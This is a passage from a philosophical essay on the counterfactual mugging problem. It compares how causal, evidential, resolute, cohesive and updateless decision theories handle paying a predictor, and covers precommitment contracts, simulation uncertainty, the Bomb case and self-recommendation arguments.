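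Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue the opposite in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They point out that an agent who selects whole policies can always act as if she had updated on all her observations, if that is the best policy, but an agent who updates cannot always follow the best policy. They conclude that policy selectors do better wherever the two methods differ. They measure success from before the observation, and by that measure they are right. DiGiovanni replies to a similar argument that the policy is best only from the standpoint of someone still uncertain about something the agent now knows. Assuming that she should adopt that standpoint presupposes the argument's conclusion.

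### When a contract would help

Hearing about the game in advance does not help an agent who can only make resolutions, because a resolution does not change her payoffs after tails. Nesov mentions a contract that would change them, in which the agent agrees with a third party that she will lose $1,000 if she refuses the predictor's request for the $100. After tails she would choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so she would pay. Any penalty above $100 would be enough, and she would never incur it.

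An agent who can sign before the predictor makes its prediction will do so, whether she is a causal or an evidential agent. Signing ensures that she will pay after tails, and because the predictor foresees this, her expected payoff rises from $0 to $4,950. She would pay any fee below that amount to sign.

Now suppose that the predictor has already made its prediction but has not yet tossed the coin. Let q be the causal agent's probability that it has predicted she will pay. She can no longer influence the prediction, so she uses the same q for both options:

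sign: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × q × $10,000 = $5,000q − $50

don't sign: 0.5 × q × $10,000 = $5,000q

Signing is $50 worse whatever q is, so she declines the contract even if it is free. The predictor has foreseen both this and her later refusal, so she gets nothing after heads.

For the evidential agent, q depends on whether she signs. If she signs, she will pay after tails, and a perfect predictor will have predicted this, so signing is worth $4,950. Not signing is worth $0, because she will then refuse to pay, so she signs. This assumes that the predictor took the contract into account. If it had only worked out what she would do without one, signing would give her no evidence about the prediction, and she would decline to sign for the same reason as the causal agent.

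If the first chance to sign a contract to pay comes after tails, neither agent signs, because the contract would just be another way of losing $100. Nesov says that precommitment is not an option in his version because the agent hears of the game too late, but by then she would not want to precommit anyway.

| Opportunity to sign | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
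| None, though she knows of the game | Refuses after tails | Refuses after tails | $0 for both |
| Before the prediction | Signs, pays after tails | Signs, pays after tails | $4,950 for both |
| After the prediction, before the toss | Doesn't sign, refuses | Signs, pays after tails | $0 causal, $4,950 evidential |
| After she learns of tails | Doesn't sign, refuses | Doesn't sign, refuses | $0 for both |

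The toss itself matters less than the table suggests. If the coin had landed but she had not yet heard the result, her calculations would be the same as before the toss. The contract loses its value for the evidential agent when she learns that the coin landed tails, and for the causal agent either then or when the predictor makes its prediction, whichever comes first.

Everitt and colleagues find the same pattern in Newcomb's problem. Their agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The causal agent buys it before the prediction, because it leaves her with $700,000 instead of $1,000, but she would not buy it afterwards. The evidential agent never buys it, because she would take only the opaque box anyway. With the mugger, though, she does need a contract, because after tails she would refuse to pay, as the causal agent would.

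Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which a causal agent declines to bind itself, though doing so would have protected it. A researcher has copied the source code of a wealthy AI system and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident of payment. After the copying, the system gets a chance to bind itself to refuse. If it reasons causally, it declines, because the researcher's forecast depends on the copy, which the system can no longer influence, and if the virus arrives, paying will be cheaper than refusing. The researcher can predict this reasoning from the code, and so releases the virus.

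A causal agent's defence of her refusal also depends on when the prediction is made. Cooper and colleagues note that her ex ante verdict depends on when she makes the assessment and how the predictor works. If it bases its prediction on her DNA at birth, nothing she does in her lifetime can cause a favourable prediction. On every day of her life, she would have valued refusing at $50 more than paying, so she has preference consistency as well as plan consistency. Causal reasoning would favour paying only if she imagined choosing her own genes. The evidential agent cannot defend refusing in this way, because paying would have looked best to her at any time before she learned the result.

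### If she might be the simulation

All of this assumes that the agent can be certain the coin landed tails when the predictor tells her so, but she may not be entitled to that certainty. Suppose that after heads, the predictor finds out what she would have done by simulating her in enough detail that the simulation has her experiences. In the simulation, the predictor tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for $100. The simulated agent and the real one then have the same evidence, so an agent who hears the request cannot tell which one she is.

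Cooper and colleagues study this idea in Newcomb's problem. If the agent gives equal credence to being the real agent and to being the predictor's simulation, causal reasoning favours taking only the opaque box. Should she be the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to put in the million. Should she be real, leaving the other box costs her $1,000. On balance, taking the opaque box alone is better by

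0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The same reasoning applies to the mugger. Let s be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that she cares as much about the person simulated as she does about herself. If she is the simulation, paying causes the predictor to give that person $10,000, and the $100 she hands over is not real money. If she is real, paying costs her $100. She should therefore pay when

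s × $10,000 > (1 − s) × $100

which means when s is greater than 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If s is 1/2, paying is better by $4,950, exactly the ex ante value of the plan to pay.

The 1 per cent threshold also matches the 50.5 per cent threshold for the predictor's accuracy. A predictor will be right 50.5 per cent of the time if it runs the simulation after 1 per cent of heads results and guesses at random after the rest. In 1,000 games there would be about 500 real requests after tails and 5 simulated ones after heads, so someone who hears a request should have a credence of 5/505, or 1/101, that she is the simulation. Cooper and colleagues prove much more general results of this kind. They show that, under certain conditions, a causal agent with suitable beliefs about which copy she might be can endorse the policy that is best ex ante. They also show that no reasonable theory of such beliefs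 always makes this possible if the predictor's behaviour can jump abruptly in response to a small change in the agent's policy.

An agent who pays for this reason keeps all three premises. She considers what can still happen, uses updated beliefs and evaluates the act in front of her. She differs from the agent who refuses only in that the request does not make her certain the coin landed tails. If she hears of the game in advance, she can predict that she will pay, so the plan to pay is feasible and she adopts it. Soares and Fallenstein write that an agent who selects whole policies acts "as if it can't tell" a real observation from one in a prediction, whereas this agent actually can't tell them apart.

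Her reason for paying depends on details that Nesov leaves open. If the predictor runs its simulation before the toss, a simulated payment has only an even chance of earning anyone $10,000, and the threshold rises to about 2 per cent. If the simulation runs only after heads, but she gives the real person's money a tenth of the weight she gives her own, the threshold is about 9 per cent. And if she cares only about what happens to her, and does not regard the real person as herself, she has no reason to pay, because she would get nothing as a simulation and lose $100 as the real agent.

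The predictor may also work without simulating the agent, for instance by studying her character or proving something about how she reasons. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with the prediction even then, on the ground that anything certain to act exactly as she does should count as a copy of her. This is much harder to believe of a calculation than of a detailed simulation with experiences like hers. Nesov's stipulation that the predictor is absolutely honest also weakens the case for paying. If it would not tell even a simulation that the coin had landed tails when it had landed heads, then anyone who hears the request can be sure that she is real, and a sophisticated agent would lose $100 for nothing by paying.

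## Theories that pay the mugger

An agent who thinks she may be a simulation can pay the mugger and still accept the three premises of the argument for refusing: separability, updated beliefs, and a rule that compares acts rather than whole plans. On three theories, paying can be rational even for an agent who is certain that the coin landed tails: McClennen's resolute choice, Meacham's cohesive decision theory, and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates Dai's proposal to August 2009, five months after Nesov introduced the problem.

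### Resolute choice without a resolution

Suppose a resolute agent hears about the game the day before the toss.

1. Paying if asked is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth $0, so she adopts the plan to pay.
2. The predictor foresees that she will keep to her plan, so heads would bring her $10,000.
3. The coin lands tails. Paying can no longer gain her anything, but her plan requires it, so she pays.

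What happens in step 3 depends on what resoluteness is. Kollin considers McClennen's book unclear at times and finds two ideas of resoluteness in it. Sometimes resoluteness seems to be an ability to make internal commitments, and at other times a sensitivity to the wider decision problem, including the parts the agent has already passed through. Kollin thinks an agent could have one without the other.

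An internal commitment works like a binding act that needs no contract. The agent settles the later choice when she makes her plan, so after tails she is no longer deciding whether to pay. She has not rejected any premise of the argument for refusing, because those premises describe how she evaluates an open choice, and this one is already settled. A sophisticated agent who could commit herself in this way would also adopt the plan to pay. Schwarz makes a similar point in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* about an agent who binds herself to take only the opaque box. She will take one box, but she won't decide to, because by then she is just executing her plan.

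On the second reading, she does decide whether to pay. She knows she could keep the $100, but she treats having planned to pay as a reason to pay. She therefore rejects separability, since someone who met the same request as a new problem would have no such reason. She still updates her beliefs, and is as certain as the sophisticated agent that the prize for heads is gone.

In Nesov's version, however, she learns of the game only after the coin has landed tails, so she has made no commitment or plan. If only actual plans count, she refuses to pay on both readings.

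She pays only if a plan she would have adopted also counts. McClennen considered this possibility in a note to his book, and Piper, in the chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, reports that he accepted that what someone would have resolved, had she considered the matter earlier, can be relevant to what she should choose now. Elsewhere in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper goes further, arguing that resolute choice can require people to act on commitments they never explicitly made. In her example, Phoebe must drive Timothy to the hospital as though she had promised to, because she long ago committed to being his friend.

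Phoebe's obligation comes from a commitment she actually made. The mugged agent has no history with the predictor, so a similar obligation would require either a general resolution to do whatever she would have planned, or a theory on which a hypothetical plan is binding in itself.

McClennen's own defence of resolute choice creates a further difficulty. In the passage Jaffray quotes, the arrangement between earlier and later selves must satisfy "the principle of intrapersonal optimality". The later self therefore needs some interest in the arrangement. Parfit's traveller has one, because even after she pays, her later self is $1,000 down instead of $10,000 down. The mugged agent's later self does not:

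| | If she is disposed to refuse | If she is disposed to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss (expected) | $0 | $4,950 |
| After heads | $0 | $10,000 |
| After tails | $0 | −$100 |

The arrangement benefits the self before the toss and the self after heads at the expense of the self after tails, who is the only one asked to act. The tails self could count the heads self as a party to the arrangement, but she knows that the heads self never existed. Piper would drop McClennen's requirement that resolute choice serve the agent's interests at both times and treat consistency with earlier commitments as a law of rationality, though she acknowledges that McClennen resists this. A resolute agent who pays Nesov's mugger therefore goes beyond McClennen's justification, even if his note lets her appeal to a hypothetical plan.

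### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's theory does not ask whether the agent made a plan. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that assigns one available act to every decision problem she could face. A decision problem consists of her current credences (her degrees of belief), her current utilities and the acts open to her. The "cohesive expected utility" of a strategy S is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

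Here w ranges over the ways the world could be, iu(w) is the utility she initially gives to w, and ic(w : S) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows S. She should perform the act that the best strategy assigns to the problem she faces. Meacham says that, in effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to.

Meacham devised the rule for other cases, but it is easy to apply after tails.

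1. The agent identifies her problem. She is certain of tails, and she can pay or refuse.
2. She takes two strategies that differ only in what they assign to this problem. Let m be her initial credence that she would one day be part of such a game, whichever way the coin landed.
3. By her initial credences, the strategy that pays is better by m × $4,950.
4. However small m is, this is more than zero. If no other consideration favours refusing, the best strategy pays, so she pays.

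She uses what she has learned to identify the problem she faces in step 1, but not to rank the strategies in step 3. She therefore compares strategies instead of acts, and does so without updating her beliefs, which violates separability. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) confirms more formally that an agent needs both changes to act as she would ideally have precommitted to act.

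Unlike a resolute agent, she needs no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. She has the same reason to pay whether the predictor approaches her without warning or she has had a week to prepare.

She still needs a static rule to fill in ic(w : S). On the evidential version, she pays because following the strategy is evidence of a favourable prediction. On the causal version, she pays if binding herself at the outset would have influenced the prediction. She refuses if the predictor made its prediction before she was born, because binding herself would have come too late to influence it.

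Cohesive decision theory can give bad advice to people who don't expect to follow it, because it ranks strategies by how good they would be to follow, regardless of whether the agent will follow them. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go. A sophisticated agent would rule out that plan as infeasible and stay at home.

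Meacham offers a second version, which uses the agent's current utilities and her current best estimate of her initial credences. The two versions differ when the agent's utilities change. If the television watcher's ranking before her break counts as her initial one, the first version has her stop after one episode, as a resolute agent would. The second has her start, planning to stop, and then watch another episode once her utilities have changed, as the naive agent does. The mugged agent's utilities stay the same, so she should pay under both versions.

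### Updateless decision theory

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm. It has access to its own source code, S, and to a string, X, that contains all its memories and sensory data. It must choose an output, Y. The theory that grew out of this selects the best policy, which *Updateless Decision Theory* defines as the best mapping from observations to actions as estimated by the agent's prior beliefs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a mapping f as

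EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E is a possible course of events, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to E if she implements f. She finds the best mapping, f*, before she looks at any input. When an input X arrives, she returns f*(X).

In Dai's original theory, the agent chose an output only for the input she had received. McAllister cites Dai's correction, which has her choose a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. This matters when agents with different inputs need to coordinate. Suppose two copies of an agent are numbered 1 and 2, each must choose A or B, and they win a prize only if they choose differently. Neither copy can find its best output by considering its own number alone. An agent who compares complete mappings can settle on "A if I am 1, B if I am 2", and both copies will follow it.

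In the mugging, the only input that calls for a choice is X, "the coin landed tails and the predictor is asking for $100".

1. A mapping that sends X to "pay" is worth $4,950.
2. A mapping that sends X to "refuse" is worth $0.
3. So f*(X) is "pay".
4. X arrives, and the agent hands over the $100.

She never repeats the calculation with a probability of zero for heads. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, her decision logically affects both the heads and tails universes, which have equal weight, and learning that she is in the tails universe does not change this.

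An updateless agent rejects the same premises as a cohesive one, but compares policies differently. A causal agent imagines changing only her physical act and its effects, whereas an updateless agent, as Soares and Fallenstein explain, imagines changing the output of her decision algorithm wherever it runs. If the predictor computed her choice before she was born, it computed the output of that algorithm, so the prediction varies with her policy. She therefore pays in this case, although the causal version of cohesive decision theory recommends refusing. The evidential version also recommends paying, but it would count any correlation between her strategy and the prediction, even one that did not come from a shared computation.

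| | Premises rejected | What she does in Nesov's version |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute, by internal commitment | None | Refuses, having made no commitment |
| Resolute, by sensitivity to the wider problem | Separability | Pays only if plans she would have made count |
| Cohesive | All three | Pays, though on the causal version only if she could have influenced the prediction |
| Updateless | All three | Pays |

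### Acting for a prize that is gone

Anyone who pays after tails gives up $100 for the sake of an outcome she knows did not happen. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. If the predictor told you that you would have received $10,000, but that you had refused to pay when it simulated your response to tails, you would wish you were the sort of person who pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person now, which means paying when asked. Another reader objected that they are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed.

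A sophisticated agent can agree that a disposition to pay was worth having before the coin toss, as it was for Parfit's hitchhiker, and still deny that paying is rational once the coin has landed tails.

Other readers discussed a version with higher stakes, in which the predictor would have explained how to build a safe and friendly artificial intelligence after heads, but asks you to murder 15 people after tails. One reader said that he would do it. Another thought it more likely that he had gone insane than that he had met such a predictor, and a third objected that this avoided the question. If the benefit after heads is large enough, and the agent's utilities reflect only how many people live, the reasoning that favours giving up $100 also favours the murders. The agent could avoid this conclusion by assigning a large negative utility to committing murder, but that would change her utilities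 without changing the theory.

Meacham answers a general version of the complaint, that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences rather than her initial ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility from now on, the complaint assumes that standard decision theory is correct. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the agent who pays is acting reasonably by her current credences.

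This shows that the complaint is not a proof, but it is not a reason to pay. For a reason, Meacham relies on intuitions about cases. He holds that we are justified in accepting a version of his theory to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct. By that standard, anyone who finds it absurd to pay the mugger has some evidence against the theory. Meacham himself lists a similar verdict among the theory's counterintuitive results. On the evidential form of his theory, an agent who can see the million in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should leave the extra $1,000 behind.

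### The bomb in the left box

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case called Bomb, in which acting on the prior ranking kills the agent. She must take one of two open boxes. She can see that the left box contains a bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, which makes one mistake in 10²⁴ cases, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that she would take the right one. It left a note saying that it had predicted she would take the right box.

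A sophisticated agent pays $100 and lives. MacAskill directed the case against functional decision theory, a close relative of Dai's theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes functional decision theory as updatelessness combined with an alternative notion of causality. An agent who follows functional decision theory compares policies for what to do on seeing the bomb. Let L be the value of her life in dollars.

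take the right box: almost exactly −$100

take the left box: −L / 10²⁴

If her policy is to take the left box, the predictor almost always foresees this and leaves no bomb, so she gets the box for free. That policy is better unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. She therefore takes the left box even though she can see the bomb in it.

Among the other theories, the evidential version of cohesive decision theory also takes the left box. The causal version takes the right box if the predictor acted before the agent's starting point, and so does a resolute agent who recognises only plans she really made.

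Defenders of the left box reply that agents who would take it almost never see a bomb. They say that for each one who burns, about 10²⁴ others save $100, and that a policy should be judged on all of them. The critic answers that the agent is not choosing for those others, because she already knows that she is the exception. This is the same disagreement as in the mugging, with different numbers. The mugged agent had a 50 per cent chance of a small loss, while the agent with the bomb had a tiny chance of a terrible one, but ranking plans by prior expected value treats both risks the same way. Someone who pays the mugger only because the prior ranking settles what to do must therefore take the left box too.

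She could try to distinguish the two by appealing to the simulation. If the predictor's simulation of her also seemed to see a bomb and a note, she might suspect that she was the simulation, especially if she was about to take the left box. If she was, taking it would keep the bomb away from the real agent. But this drops the stipulation that she knows she is facing a real bomb, and without that stipulation she doesn't need an updateless theory to justify taking the left box.

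Dai has acknowledged that cases like this have some force for human beings. People seem to have "indexical" values, meaning that they care specially about the person they are and the situation they are in. His theory leaves no room for these values because it assigns utilities to whole courses of events. He says that he did not entirely intend this assumption, and that it is unclear how to remove it without losing the theory's attractive properties.

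### Which prior to use

With a fair coin, it hardly matters how far back the agent goes for her prior, since any sensible one gives heads a probability of 1/2. In general, if her prior probability for heads is h, the plan to pay is better when

h × $10,000 > (1 − h) × $100

which means when h is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

Suppose the predictor uses a fact of arithmetic instead of a coin. It asks for $100 because the first decimal digit of pi, which is 1, is odd, and says that it would have rewarded a payer if the digit had been even. An agent whose prior includes elementary mathematics gives an even digit a probability of zero and refuses, while an agent who goes back to a state in which she had not learned any digits gives it about 1/2 and pays. Paying for the sake of a different value of pi seems even stranger than doing so for a different coin toss. If the predictor uses the trillionth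 digit, which the agent may never have computed, the case looks more like the original.

Martín Soto, whose claim about dynamic instability Kollin was answering, argues that an agent must decide whether to update on each piece of information, and that nobody has found a simple way to make that decision. Updating on a fact lets her act on better information, but she then loses the ability to coordinate with the selves she would have been if the fact had been different. If she fixes her prior too early, she may later act on beliefs that she has every reason to think are mistaken. She can update on some facts and not others, but then whether she pays the mugger depends on which facts she updates on.

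Meacham considers three candidates for the initial credences in his theory. The most literal is the agent's first actual credences, but he finds it arbitrary to prefer her first credences to, say, her last. He is more attracted to her "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. The third is the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation. If rationality fixes a single ur-prior for everyone, the theory gives a definite answer, though perhaps one that nobody can calculate. If rationality allows different people to have different ur-priors, two people with the same evidence and values, facing the same predictor, may have to act differently.

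Demski and Garrabrant consider updateless decision theory an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but they see a further limit, because it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. Most people whom Nesov's predictor might approach will never have thought of such a game. Ur-priors partly solve this problem, because they describe what an agent ought to have believed without evidence rather than what she happened to have considered, but she then has to work out those beliefs now.

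### A predictor who rewards refusers

A reader of Nesov's article proposed a second predictor, No-mega. It predicts what the agent would do if she had never met No-mega and the mugger asked her for $100. It gives her $10,000 if she would refuse and nothing if she would pay. It doesn't ask her anything or offer her a choice.

Suppose she will meet one of the two predictors, and let p be the probability that it is No-mega. Then

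pay if asked: (1 − p) × $4,950

refuse if asked: p × $10,000

An updateless agent should pay the mugger when p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 33 per cent, and refuse when p is above that. Another reader put the threshold at 9/29, about 31 per cent, by treating the request as one for $1,000.

Schwarz describes a similar predictor in a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent can again take only an opaque box or also take a transparent one containing $1,000, but now the opaque box contains $1,000,000 only if she would have taken both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so those who would have taken one box in the original problem get $1,000, and those who would have taken both get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this predictor is more far-fetched than the original. He concludes that, without more information about the world, we cannot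 say which disposition would serve someone better.

Nesov replied that the agent should precommit to paying in exactly the situation he described. Once the mugger is in front of her, she can be nearly certain that it exists, while No-mega is as improbable as before. A sophisticated agent could use this evidence, but it is less clear that an updateless agent can. An updateless agent is supposed to rank policies by the beliefs she had before she learned anything, and by those beliefs her policy towards the mugger may also affect what she gets in worlds where No-mega appears and the mugger never does. If she updates on the mugger's existence, she needs to explain why she doesn't also update on the coin.

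She can instead argue about the prior. For every No-mega, one can imagine a predictor who rewards people for being willing to pay. If she has no reason to think either kind more likely, their effects cancel out, and her ranking depends only on the mugger's own offer. This symmetry is plausible for predictors she knows nothing about, but it is an assumption about her prior that she would need to defend.

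A reader of Schwarz's post gave a more empirical answer, that people often judge one another's character and reward those they expect to be trustworthy, while hardly anyone rewards the opposite. If this is right, the disposition to take one box, or to pay, could do better in ordinary life. Schwarz wondered in reply how many everyday cases have this structure, since people care about integrity, reputation and each other as well as money. An ordinary decision theory can explain why someone with those concerns keeps a promise.

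A sophisticated agent can refuse after tails without estimating p or deciding how far back her prior should go.

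## Whether the refusal counts against sophisticated choice

After tails, a sophisticated agent keeps the $100 that a payer hands over. But before the toss, her plan was worth $4,950 less than the payer's, and critics have tried in several ways to turn this difference into an objection to sophisticated choice. The most direct way is to compare how much money the two agents make.

### Who ends up richer

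Suppose 1,000 people who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse each play Nesov's game once. The predictor is perfect, and half the coins in each group land heads.

| | After heads | After tails | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 payers | 500 × $10,000 = $5,000,000 | 500 × (−$100) = −$50,000 | $4,950,000 |
| 1,000 refusers | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The argument against refusing runs as follows.

1. If the followers of one theory can expect to end up richer than the followers of another, that is a reason to favour the first theory.
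2. People whose theory tells them to pay can expect to end up richer than sophisticated agents.
3. So there is a reason to favour a theory that tells people to pay.

Meacham states a principle like the first premise, and the table supports the second. The argument is familiar from Newcomb's problem, where evidential agents usually get a million dollars and causal agents a thousand. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended the causal side, replied that a predictor who rewards irrational choices will make irrational people rich. Meacham finds this reply unsatisfying because it shows only that the causal position is consistent.

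Someone who refuses the mugger can better reply by comparing only the people the predictor asks for money. It asks only when the coin has landed tails, so it asks 500 payers and 500 refusers, and each of these refusers is $100 better off than each of these payers. An agent who hears the request knows that she is one of these 1,000 people.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug, who changes one thing, controls for the rest and sees who does better. Greene points out that the decision theorist could change either the act or the decision theory. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. Whatever the agent sees, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one. But people whose theory tells them to take one box usually find a million dollars in it, and people whose theory tells them to take both usually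 don't. Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is really about which of these tests to run.

In the mugging, if we change only the act among people who have heard the request, refusing is better by $100. If we change the theory and average over both sides of the coin, paying is better by $4,950. If we change the theory but keep the coin at tails, refusing is again better by $100. This third test has no counterpart in the transparent Newcomb problem, because a person's theory affects what she will see in the boxes but doesn't affect the mugger's coin. So even someone who wants to test theories rather than acts must decide whether to count the heads outcome, which the agent knows did not happen.

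A payer may answer that any good gamble looks bad if we count only the people who lost it. Householders who insured against fire and had no fire are poorer than neighbours who didn't insure, but it was still sensible to insure. However, they paid before they knew whether there would be a fire, whereas the mugger is more like an insurer who first asks for the premium at the end of a year without a fire.

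Comparisons within a smaller group can mislead, though. Meacham describes a case by Frank Arntzenius in which someone bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win it. People who back the Red Sox do $1 better than people who back the Yankees, both among those told they will win and among those told they will lose. Yet someone who always backs the Yankees can expect to gain $7 over the series, while always backing the Red Sox has an expected loss of $7.

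Comparing people within the smaller groups is misleading here because each group combines people whose games go differently. If two people both hear that they will win, the one who bet on the Yankees will see the Yankees win, and the one who bet on the Red Sox will see the Red Sox win. But the people whom the mugger asks for money all had coins that landed tails, so the payers among them are $100 poorer only because they paid.

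### Rewriting oneself before the toss

In the 2024 discussion in which Kollin defended the sophisticated agent's consistency, Dai raised a different objection. Dai argued that if the agent could rewrite herself to follow any decision theory before hearing how the coin landed, she would turn herself into an agent who pays.

Kollin connected this with self-recommendation. According to Meacham, Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision method for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so we can apply a decision theory to the choice between theories. In Meacham's terms, a theory is self-recommending, given certain beliefs and utilities, if the comprehensive strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks best.

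Meacham does not expect a theory to be self-recommending for everyone. Someone who expects to forget how a coin landed before she can bet on it would prefer her later choices to follow another rule, and so would someone who expects her values to change. He therefore considers only agents who expect to update by conditionalisation, keep the same utilities and almost certainly follow their theory. The mugged agent meets all three conditions. Before the prediction and the toss, she values the strategy of paying at $4,950 and the strategy of refusing, which she will carry out, at $0, so her theory is not self-recommending.

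Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that no theory with this defect can be correct.

1. Suppose that a theory is correct, so the options it permits are exactly the rational ones.
2. Suppose that, when the options are decision theories, it does not permit choosing itself.
3. It can never be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory whose verdicts are correct.
4. Then the theory is wrong about the choice between theories, so it is not correct after all.

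He does not claim that every theory that passes the test is correct, since a theory that permits everything recommends itself.

Expected utility theory passes in the setting Pettigrew studies. In his example, a patient must choose between two medicines with expected utilities of 5.4 and 6. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that she will face this choice. A strategy of taking the worse medicine would lower her expected utility by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and would not affect what she gets from any other choice. The same is true of every problem she might face, so always maximising expected utility is the best strategy, as in the branch-by-branch proof.

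The test can still rule theories out in this setting. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek find that theories that accommodate attitudes to risk undermine themselves for some ways of being uncertain about which decisions lie ahead. But Pettigrew assumes, as Leonard Savage did, that the agent's options are independent of the state of the world. The mugger breaks this assumption, which makes the argument's third premise doubtful. When someone pays people for their dispositions, using a correct theory can leave them worse off, just as using correct arithmetic would if a billionaire paid people to get their sums wrong.

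A predictor could penalise the followers of any theory. For example, it could give a million dollars to everyone except those who use updateless decision theory, who would then have reason to rewrite themselves. Defenders of paying can fairly object that Nesov's predictor looks only at what the agent would do after tails, and would reward her for paying no matter which theory she followed. They could therefore limit the test to predictors who respond only to choices.

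Updateless decision theory will then normally pass, because it requires carrying out the strategy with the highest ex ante value. But the limited test uses the same standard. The sophisticated agent fails only when she ranks the strategies from before the toss. If she applies the test after tails, with her updated beliefs, refusing is worth $0 and paying is worth −$100, so her theory passes.

Kollin thought that sophisticated choice might well undermine itself, but that this could depend on how one interprets the theory. If it simply ranks the acts open to the agent, and rewriting herself is one of them, then she should rewrite herself, for the same reason that she should sign a contract to pay. But if she can only decide to adopt another theory, without changing how she will choose later, then as a sophisticated agent she predicts that she would abandon that theory after tails. The strategy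 of paying is therefore not feasible, and her own theory recommends the best feasible strategy.

Even an agent who could rewrite herself would not want to pay every counterfactual mugger. A causal agent would want her new self to pay only if the mugger made the prediction after she rewrote herself. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) recommends rewriting oneself to stop updating the beliefs one has at that moment, which include what one has already learned. Such an agent would still refuse to pay if she knew when she rewrote herself that the mugger's coin had landed tails.

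### Losses that binding would prevent

If the sophisticated agent would have bound herself to pay, one might say she missed out on the money because she had no chance to bind herself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory this way in 2004.

In their example, as Meacham describes it, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many, she will lose her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her. Taking one more piece cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one, so whichever others she takes, she is better off taking the piece in front of her. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after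 100 pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius and his co-authors do not blame Eve's decision theory. They hold that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind." Meacham calls the idea behind this the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result is not a mark against the theory. The sophisticated agent can apply it to the mugging:

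1. A loss that only agents who cannot bind themselves suffer is no mark against their theory.
2. Sophisticated agents miss the $4,950 only when they cannot bind themselves.
3. So missing it is no mark against sophisticated choice.

The second premise is not always true of causal agents. Once the prediction has been made, they decline to bind themselves, so they miss the money even when they could have had it. The principle therefore helps evidential agents more than causal ones.

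Meacham rejects the first premise by comparing it with a defence of causal decision theory. In a case by Gibbard and Harper, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death has already made an appointment in the city where it predicts he will be. Whichever city he decides on, he then has reason to think that Death is waiting there, and causal reasoning favours the other. Some defenders of causal decision theory point out that this instability tends to disappear if he can perform a "mixed act", such as tossing a coin to choose the city. If Death cannot predict the coin, the man also has an even chance of surviving.

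But a man with a coin that Death cannot predict faces a different problem from the man in the original case. Meacham says that being able to use such a coin would be desirable, as would being omniscient, but a theory's good advice to an omniscient person does not excuse its bad advice to ordinary people. He thinks the Binding Principle involves the same mistake. Eve would be all right if she could bind herself, but she would then be in a different situation.

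He accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault for a result that no theory could avoid unless the agent binds herself. This does not help the sophisticated agent, because an agent who follows Meacham's own cohesive theory, for example, pays without binding herself.

I think Meacham is right that a good result in one problem cannot excuse a bad result in another.

But his rebuttal works only where the result is actually bad. Eve's result clearly is, because she would rather have stopped, and she has this preference before the first offer, during the offers and after the last one. The mugged agent prefers refusing when she refuses, and afterwards she still has the $100 she would otherwise have lost. The dispute is over whether she has made a mistake, so a critic cannot simply count her refusal as a bad result.

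Schwarz draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with mixed acts. He has argued that ideally rational agents must be able to randomise, and he is somewhat sympathetic to the view that they must also be able to bind themselves. On that view, an agent who cannot bind herself falls short of the ideal, but the decision theory she follows may still be correct. In Nesov's version, the ability would help her only if she had used it before she heard of the game. Schwarz notes that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn endorses binding oneself in advance to take one box in any Newcomb problem, and an agent could likewise bind herself in advance to pay counterfactual muggers.

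### A mugger who asks either way

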